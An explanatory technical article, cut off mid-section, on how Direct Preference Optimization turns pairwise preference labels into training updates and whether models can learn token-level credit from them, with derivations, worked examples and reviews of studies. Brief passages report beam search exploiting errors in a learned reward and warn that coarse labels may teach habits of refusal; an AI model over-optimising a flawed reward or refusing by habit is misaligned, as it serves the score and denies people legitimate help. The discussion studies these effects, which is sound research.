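# What binary preference labels can and cannot teach a language model about the parts of its answers

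## How a pairwise label trains a model

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of documents. The resulting model is fluent but does not reliably follow instructions or answer helpfully, so developers train it further. One common method is to have a person or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, then adjust the language model to favour that response over the other. The pick is called a pairwise label. It records which response was judged better, but not how much better, where in the text the difference lies, or why.

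Pairwise labels are appealing largely because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. But a response is long, and the label is a single bit. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) note in *Se-DPO* that a factual error in one token can flip a label, while filler words rarely affect anyone's judgement. Yet training on the label adjusts the model's probabilities throughout both responses. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn from many such labels which parts of its answers led people to prefer or reject them. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly how a label changes the model. The usual reference point is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name.

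### Tokens, probabilities and preference data

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then samples one token, appends it and moves on to the next position. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

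$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. In this case the policy is the language model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The scores for single tokens discussed later depend on this sum.

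Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing" (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Some labels come from people. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov's team used, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Other labels come from machines. Zhao and colleagues had each of their models write five responses to every prompt, ranked them with an automatic scorer called ArmoRM, and kept the top response as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. ArmoRM gave every response a numerical score, but the pairs record only which of the two responses scored higher.

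### From labels to rewards

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

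$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Because only the difference between the two rewards matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Comparing two responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether both were excellent or both were poor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and the derivation of DPO uses this equivalence.

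The older way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes the hidden reward literally and builds a model of it. The work has three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example responses. They then train an explicit reward model $r_\phi$, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model:

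$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this phase. Without the penalty, the language model could begin to produce kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

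RLHF does have a way to assign credit to single tokens. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, and every earlier token receives only its part of the penalty (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*). PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate from a partial response how well the whole will score. A token gets credit if the estimate rises after it and blame if the estimate falls. The quality of these estimates for language models is still debated, according to Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). RLHF holds four models in memory at once, while DPO, which drops the value model among other parts, holds two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

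### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same goal as the last phase of RLHF. For some reward function $r$, find the policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It equals the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

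Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - r(x, y)/\beta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$:

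$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y')/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to other responses, as it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same extra reward makes it only about 1.2 times as likely.

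This formula gives the ideal policy for any reward, but nobody can compute it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The way round this is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\, \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

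Here $\rho^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of the response: how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale. The reward now appears as a function of its own optimal policy. The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When the expression goes into that model, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

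$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, \rho^*(y_w) - \beta\, \rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

What remains is to put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Training averages this loss over the dataset. It has the same shape as the loss of the explicit reward model, with $r_\phi(x, y)$ replaced by

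$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\, \rho_\theta(y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

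Forcing a reward into this form does not restrict what it can express at the level of whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. DPO also worked in practice, at least on the models they tried, which had up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 judging summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

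### One weight for every token

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, c \,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big], \qquad c = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$$

The symbol $c$ follows Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. It is a single number between 0 and 1, equal to one minus the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the observed label. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and $c$ is 0.5. It moves towards 0 as the model comes to rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, and towards 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round.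 It acts as a learning rate that adapts to each pair, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it. Rafailov's team found that a naive version of the method without this weight could make a model degenerate, and their samples include summaries that break down into one repeated word.

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the gradient is too. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) write it out in *TAB-PO*:

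$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, c \left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor $\beta c$ is outside the sums and has no index $t$, so it is the same for every token. The word that decided the comparison gets the same multiplier as a comma three sentences later, with a plus sign if they are in the chosen response and a minus sign if they are in the rejected one.

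Tokens move by different amounts even though they share the same multiplier. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If the token in the response currently has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, so the push on that logit is tiny for a token at 99% and strong for one at 10%. This variation depends on the probability the model gave the token, not on how much the token mattered to the person who chose. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) puts a separate weight in front of each token's gradient instead of the equal multiplier. If every weight is one over the length of the response, the method reduces to plain DPO.

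The formula also constrains only the difference between the two responses, so the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Yuan's team analysed this problem at length.

### The implicit reward, token by token

The same sum splits the implicit reward of a response into one term per token:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

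Each $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward of a single token, positive if training made that token more likely at that position and negative if it made it less likely. Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors build a theory on this decomposition, in which the model's logits form a Q-function, an estimate of total future reward for each possible next token. The decomposition itself is just arithmetic and would hold for any two language models, including two that were never trained on preference labels. Having a score for every token is therefore not evidence that the scores match what the labeller reacted to.

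When both responses begin with the same words, the model gives each token in the shared opening the same probability in both, because the preceding text is also the same. These tokens therefore contribute equally to both implicit rewards and cancel out of the margin, and their gradient terms, which have opposite signs, cancel exactly. Fodeh and colleagues point out that if the model is uncertain in the shared opening, the pair does nothing directly to help it there.

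The cancellation stops after the first difference, even where the two texts look the same. A closing bracket that follows a correct word has different preceding text from one that follows a wrong word, so the model may assign the two brackets different probabilities, and their gradients need not match. This matters a good deal in the setting Fodeh's team studied, where a model extracts facts from a document into structured records and the two records in a pair may differ in one label. In the team's two datasets, only 20.0% and 13.4% of the tokens, on average, bore directly on whether a record was right. The rest were field names, punctuation and other structural text, and any of it that came after the first difference received the same multiplier as the wrong label.

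### A worked pair

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney." Let each word and full stop be one token, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. The log-probabilities below are invented for a model partway through training.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (both responses) | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
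| capital (both) | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| is (both) | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Canberra (chosen) | −1.20 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| full stop after Canberra (chosen) | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Sydney (rejected) | −0.90 | −2.70 | −1.80 |
| full stop after Sydney (rejected) | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

The log-ratios add up to +1.00 for the chosen response and −2.00 for the rejected one. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives implicit rewards of 0.10 and −0.20, so the margin is 0.30. The three opening words add 0.10 to each total, so leaving them out gives the same margin, 0.1 × (0.90 + 2.10) = 0.30.

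The implicit reward now gives the observed label a probability of σ(0.30) = 0.574. The loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the margin was zero. The weight $c$ is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, down from 0.5. If the labeller had preferred Sydney, the margin would be −0.30, the loss 0.854 and the weight 0.574, and the next step would be larger and in the opposite direction.

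Every token in the pair has the same multiplier, 0.1 × 0.426 = 0.0426. The trained model gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.67, so the push on its logit is 0.0426 × 0.33, or 0.014. The full stop after it has a probability of about 0.82 and gets a push of 0.0077, more than half that of the decisive word, though no reader would have noticed it. In this pair, little else contributes to the update alongside "Canberra". If each response had continued for another two hundred tokens about parliament and population, those tokens would all have had the same multiplier.

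### Credit assignment, and three properties of the label

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response contributed to its overall judgement, for better or worse. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. A language model fits this description if each token counts as an action and the text so far as the situation. A token's share of the reward is called its token credit. Zhang defines this more strictly as the average difference in final reward between keeping the token and replacing it with a specified alternative, with the rest of the response finished by the same procedure in both cases. Under this definition, a token's credit varies with the alternative and the procedure chosen.

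Length makes the problem harder. A typical response in early RLHF ran to about 500 tokens, according to Zhang, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When a response that long receives only one final reward, it is unclear which tokens deserve credit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason credit assignment is still an active research problem. Some reinforcement learning methods apply the same multiplier to every token of a response, as DPO does.

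Another approach is to collect finer labels. An outcome label judges a whole response, for instance by whether its final answer is correct, while a step label judges one step within it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model solutions to mathematics problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. These labels therefore convey the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is incorrect.

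*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) treats pairwise preferences over whole responses as an extension of outcome labels. Neither kind of label shows which part of a response was better or worse, though they differ in other respects. A pairwise label has three distinct properties. It is binary, so it does not show how much better the preferred response was. It is relative, so it does not show whether either response was good. It applies to whole responses, so it does not show which parts made the difference. Other kinds of feedback have only some of these properties.

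| Feedback | Binary? | Relative? | Once per response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | yes | yes | yes |
| "Much better" or "slightly better" | no | yes | yes |
| Correct or incorrect final answer | yes | no | yes |
| Rating out of ten | no | no | yes |
| Preference between two versions of one step | yes | yes | no |
| Step label (positive, negative or neutral) | nearly | no | no |

Fixing one limitation of pairwise labels may leave the others in place. Ratings out of ten would distinguish a slightly better answer from a much better one, but they would not show which sentence raised the rating.

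The third property matters most for token credit, because the loss depends on a response only through its total log-ratio. If 1.00 of the negative log-ratio in the Canberra example moved from "Sydney" to the full stop after it, the word would have −0.80 and the full stop −1.30. The full stop would then carry most of the blame, but the margin, the loss and the weight would not change. This pair therefore cannot distinguish between the two ways of dividing the blame. Other pairs might, since "Sydney" and the full stop will appear in them alongside different tokens.

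## The case that token credit can be learned from whole-response labels

On the optimistic view, a single preference pair doesn't show which words made one response better, but a model can learn this token credit from a large dataset of pairs. Its implicit rewards would then be high for words that improved a response and low for words that damaged it. Rafailov and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *From r to Q*, which derives DPO a second time, token by token. Zhang concludes from their result that any model trained on preferences already encodes credit assignment, which may therefore be a "free" byproduct of alignment training. The mathematics behind the claim is sound, but the accompanying experiments are small.

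### Writing as a series of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats a response as a single choice among all possible responses, while the token-level derivation treats it as a series of decisions, one for each token. The state before each decision is the prompt plus every token so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The decision is the next token $y_t$, and adding it to the text gives the next state $s_{t+1}$. The series ends when the model produces an end-of-response token.

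Suppose that each token earns some reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, which may be zero for every token except the last. The Bradley-Terry model now applies to the sum of these rewards over a response. The goal of training is the same as before, a high total reward with little divergence from the reference model. Three quantities describe how well a response is going:

- The value $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest average reward, net of the divergence penalty, that any policy can collect from this point on. It is zero once the response has ended.
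- The Q-value $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ is the reward for a particular next token plus the value of the state it leads to.
- The advantage $A^*(s_t, y_t)$ is the Q-value minus the value of the current state. It measures how much better this token is than the average choice at this point.

In symbols,

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad A^*(s_t, y_t) = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

Choosing the next token is a small version of the problem that DPO's first derivation solved for whole responses, and it has the same kind of solution, with the token's Q-value in the place of the response's reward:

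$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, e^{(Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, y)/\beta}$$

The value does the rescaling here, as the partition function did before. Taking logarithms of the first formula and substituting the definition of the Q-value gives the central identity:

$$\beta\big[\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = A^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

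The left-hand side is the implicit reward of a single token, with the optimal policy in the place of the trained model. The right-hand side is the reward the token earns directly plus the change it makes to the response's prospects. A token with no reward of its own still gets credit if it leads somewhere promising. PPO needs its value model to estimate this kind of credit, whereas here two language models are enough to calculate it. (Rafailov and colleagues count $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as part of the Q-value, which makes the model's logits the Q-values themselves. The identity comes out the same.)

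When the identity is added up over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt survives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(x)$$

Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels from the comparison and the DPO loss is unchanged. The new derivation therefore changes only how the token scores are interpreted, not how the model is trained. Later methods rely on this interpretation. For example, *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the log-ratio as an advantage and multiplies it by a quality score for the sentence that contains the token.

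### Which token rewards this form can represent

The identity would be of limited use if some patterns of token reward had no counterpart in the form $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that there are no such patterns. For any token-level reward that generates preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, some policy expresses an equivalent reward in this form. "Equivalent" has a precise meaning here. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping:

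$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each partial text, as long as it gives zero to finished responses. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) to speed up learning with extra rewards along the way. If a robot gets a bonus for each step towards its goal and no penalty for each step away, it can collect bonuses indefinitely by walking back and forth. Rewards based on a potential prevent this, because a step back subtracts exactly what the step forward added. They proved that adding rewards of this kind never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that other added rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

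Over a whole response, the potentials cancel just as the values did. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that shaping changes the total only by the potential of the starting state, which for a language model is the prompt. Shaping can therefore move reward between tokens without affecting which response wins. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes its shaping scheme as a way to spread information from the end of a response over the token-level decisions. Shaping also leaves the advantage unchanged, because it lowers the Q-value and the value at $s_t$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s_t)$. *RED* (2024), which spreads a reward model's score over tokens, uses this fact to argue that redistributing reward preserves alignment with human preferences.

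For text, this equivalence holds between any two token-level rewards that whole-response judgements cannot distinguish. A partial text has only one history, since a model could have written its tokens in only one order. Suppose two token-level rewards give every response the same total. The difference between their running totals, counted from the prompt, then depends only on the text so far and returns to zero at the end of the response. That makes the difference a potential, so the two rewards are equivalent and share the same advantages, which are what DPO's token scores represent.

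This strong result shows what the form can express, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model, even a poorly trained one, is optimal for some token-level reward. So DPO always learns the advantages of some reward. They acknowledge that how close these are to the advantages of the true reward depends on the training data.

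### A two-token example

These quantities are easy to check in a very small language with two tokens, "a" and "b", where every response is two tokens long. The reference model picks each token with probability one half, and $\beta$ is 1. The response "aa" has a reward of 1, and the other three responses have a reward of 0.

The calculation runs backwards from the end. After a first "a", the next token leads to a reward of 1 or 0, so the value of that state is $\log\big((e^1 + e^0)/2\big) = 0.620$. After a first "b", no reward is possible and the value is 0. At the start, the value is $\log\big((e^{0.620} + e^0)/2\big) = 0.357$. The credit for each token is its own reward plus the change in value.

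| Response | Reward | Credit for first token | Credit for second token | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| ab | 0 | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| ba | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| bb | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The first "a" earns no reward directly, but it gets a credit of 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263 because it keeps "aa" possible. It gets the same credit in "ab", which fails. The negative credit there goes to the "b" that follows, because it turns a position with a value of 0.620 into a failure. After an opening "b", the second token can't change the outcome, so its credit is zero. The credits in each response add up to its reward minus 0.357, the value of the prompt.

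The value of 0.620 after a first "a" lies between 0.5, the average reward if the reference model finished the response, and 1, the reward for the best finish. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the value always lies between the average and best-case rewards. It approaches the average when $\beta$ is very large and the best case when $\beta$ is very small. Token credit therefore depends on the penalty that training uses as well as on the reward.

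The credits can be calculated without anyone judging individual tokens. From the four whole-response rewards, the optimal policy gives "aa" a probability of $e/(e+3)$, or 47.5%, and each of the others 17.5%. Adding the two responses that begin with "a" gives a first "a" a probability of 65.0%. Dividing 47.5 by 65.0 gives a second "a" after it a probability of 73.1%. The reference model gives each "a" a probability of 50%, so the credits are log(0.650/0.5) = 0.263 and log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380. The same steps work for responses of any length. If the reference model, $\beta$ and the reward of every whole response are known, each token has exactly one possible credit.

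The example also shows that shaping can move reward between tokens without changing their credit. Suppose a first "a" earned 0.5, and following it with another "a" earned 0.5 more, while following it with "b" lost 0.5. Every response would have the same total reward as before. The value after a first "a" would fall to 0.120, and its credit would be 0.5 + 0.120 − 0.357 = 0.263, as in the table.

### From exact rewards to comparisons

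A preference dataset contains choices rather than exact rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model those choices are noisy, which is useful because how often labellers prefer one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. In the two-token language, labellers would prefer "aa" to "bb" 73% of the time, since the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 0.731. If many people compared these two responses, we could calculate the gap from the share who picked "aa", even though each label is binary. Unlimited comparisons between all pairs would let us recover every reward gap, and from those gaps every token's credit.

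Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this for sequential decisions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The exact probability of each choice between complete sequences determines the reward for every reachable step, up to potential-based shaping. They stress that the result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. If people always picked the better response, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. Separate theorems address how many comparisons are enough in practice.

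People may judge behaviour by how far each action falls short of the best available (its advantage) rather than by total reward, as Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. For example, if a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two clips in which it never arrives have the same total reward, but most viewers would still prefer the one where it heads in the right direction. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that developers who fit a reward function to such preferences get an approximate advantage function instead. The two accounts make identical predictions for complete responses to the same prompt, because a response's total advantage is its total reward minus $V^*(x)$. The case for token credit therefore doesn't depend on which account is right.

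Learning token credit from whole-response labels requires varied comparisons. Suppose the only pair in the dataset is "aa" against "bb". One model might put all the credit on the first token, choosing "a" 73.1% of the time and then picking the second token at random. Another might put all the credit on the second token, picking the first at random and then choosing "a" 73.1% of the time whatever came before. Both models fit the label exactly as well as the true credit does.

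| | Credits for "aa" | Credits for "bb" | Margin | Chance that "ab" beats "ba" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True credit | +0.263, +0.380 | −0.357, 0 | 1 | 50% |
| All on first token | +0.380, 0 | −0.620, 0 | 1 | 73% |
| All on second token | 0, +0.380 | 0, −0.620 | 1 | 27% |

The margin is 1 in every row, so the DPO loss is the same too. A million more labels on this pair would not distinguish the three models, because they all already predict the correct rate of 73%. Labels on "ab" against "ba" would rule out at least two of them, because the models predict different rates for that pair. In this language, three pairs that link all four responses would determine every token's credit, if enough people labelled each pair.

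Hejna and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. Their method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited preferences, but with a finite dataset many policies can fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Denser data helped in their experiments on simulated robot-arm tasks, where the method matched earlier reinforcement learning approaches and, with denser comparisons, beat them on five of six tasks.

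Unlimited comparisons are a much less realistic assumption for language models than for the two-token language. A dataset may contain only one labelled pair for each prompt, and no dataset could determine token credit by covering every possible response. If a model still learns token credit, it must do so by generalising. The same parameters produce every response, so an update that penalises an invented fact in one summary may also lower the scores of invented facts elsewhere. The theorems neither guarantee nor rule out this generalisation.

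### The job-offer test

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of such generalisation in Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it with DPO for one pass through 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, with about 5% held out.

In their main example, the writer of a post has told an interviewer to expect a salary between $38,000 and $45,000, has been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wonders whether to negotiate. The team took a correct summary of the post and made a second version with two errors, changing the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They then computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions and coloured each token by its reward. They report that the two errors stand out in the coloured text, while the other tokens have similar scores in both versions.

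The second error, "management position", matters more than the first because a crude score might have marked down everything after the false salary. The team reports reasonable scores for the words in between and a separate response to the second error. They see this as a promising sign of "stitching", the ability to combine good parts of different examples into a response that never appeared in the data. Two other examples follow the same pattern, with a "busted knee" inserted into a summary about running and an "iPhone" into one about cameras.

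The team describes this test as qualitative. It shows coloured text for three posts and does not measure how often the lowest-scoring token is the wrong one. The errors are also easy ones, since each contradicts or goes beyond the post in a word or two. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability rules out the simple explanation that "250k" scores badly just because it is unlikely text. But preference training might produce scores like these by making a model less likely to write anything the post does not support, even if the model learned little about what makes other kinds of summary better or worse. The team called for larger studies, and later ones have been less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found nearly uniform DPO rewards across the tokens of an example pair, and Zhao and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens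 changed considerably during training.

### Searching with the learned scores

Some systems improve a response by exploring several continuations and using a separate value model to decide which to pursue. The token-level theory also implies that if a DPO model were exactly optimal, its own probabilities would already contain that information. The reward of a partial continuation, minus the divergence penalty, plus the value of the state it reaches would equal $\beta$ times the continuation's log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on the starting text. The continuation with the highest total would therefore be the most probable one, so a search could rank continuations by probability.

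Beam search is a standard way to look for probable text. It keeps a fixed number of partial responses, called beams, extends each by a token, and retains the most probable results. Rafailov and colleagues applied it to DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare their summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-preferred ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single beam. With more beams, the gain reversed and the summaries became much longer. In one sample with 20 beams, the model finishes its summary and then starts copying the post from the beginning.

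The team interprets the reversal as over-optimisation, in which a search finds text that scores well because of errors in a learned reward. This fits the theory that searching over an imperfect reward should help at first and then do harm. It also limits what the gain can show about token credit, because a wider search would not lead to worse summaries if the scores were accurate for all kinds of text.

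The initial gain has other possible explanations too. By default, the team sampled at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's full probabilities. Beam search looks for likelier text, so it avoids some unlucky draws whether or not the model has learned which tokens matter. The same pattern appeared in a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same summarisation data, although its win rate peaked at two beams and the benefit was smaller. Beam search therefore gives a DPO model a useful boost, but the boost is indirect evidence about credit for individual words.

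### Step scores from outcome labels

The best quantitative support comes from mathematics. Yuan, Li and their co-authors showed that the token-level interpretation holds for any training loss that defines a response's reward as $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The loss need not be DPO or use pairs, and "correct" and "incorrect" labels are enough. The sum of the log-ratios up to any point is then a kind of average of the final reward over possible endings, weighted towards the better ones. This holds exactly, but only for the reward implied by the trained model, which may differ from the true reward.

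To test the idea, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each. The labels recorded only whether each final answer was right. For the DPO version, the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then used the log-ratios to score every step of new solutions, gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and selected the highest-scoring solution from a batch.

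This approach picked correct solutions more often than the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. Collecting step labels that way took 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes alone. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the outcome-trained model did not improve it further.

These results show that labels on whole solutions can produce useful step scores, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong and each problem has several labelled attempts. They are weaker evidence about token credit, because the test measures whether the model chooses a good solution, not whether its scores locate the mistake. A model could give the low score to the wrong step of a flawed solution and still reject that solution.

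## The case that a binary label leaves out too much

A pairwise label leaves out how much better one answer is, where the two differ and why the difference matters. If two answers about a painkiller are identical except that one gives a dangerous dose, the label records that the safe answer won. The label would be the same if the losing answer's only error were a misspelling of the drug's name.

Critics of binary labels object to different omissions, and fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, highlighting the incorrect dose in an answer would locate the error but not show how serious it was. Binary labels also omit the reason for a preference, which causes problems when a model has to generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal or formatting but not subtle truthfulness.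 This could happen even if every label were correct.

### Counting the information

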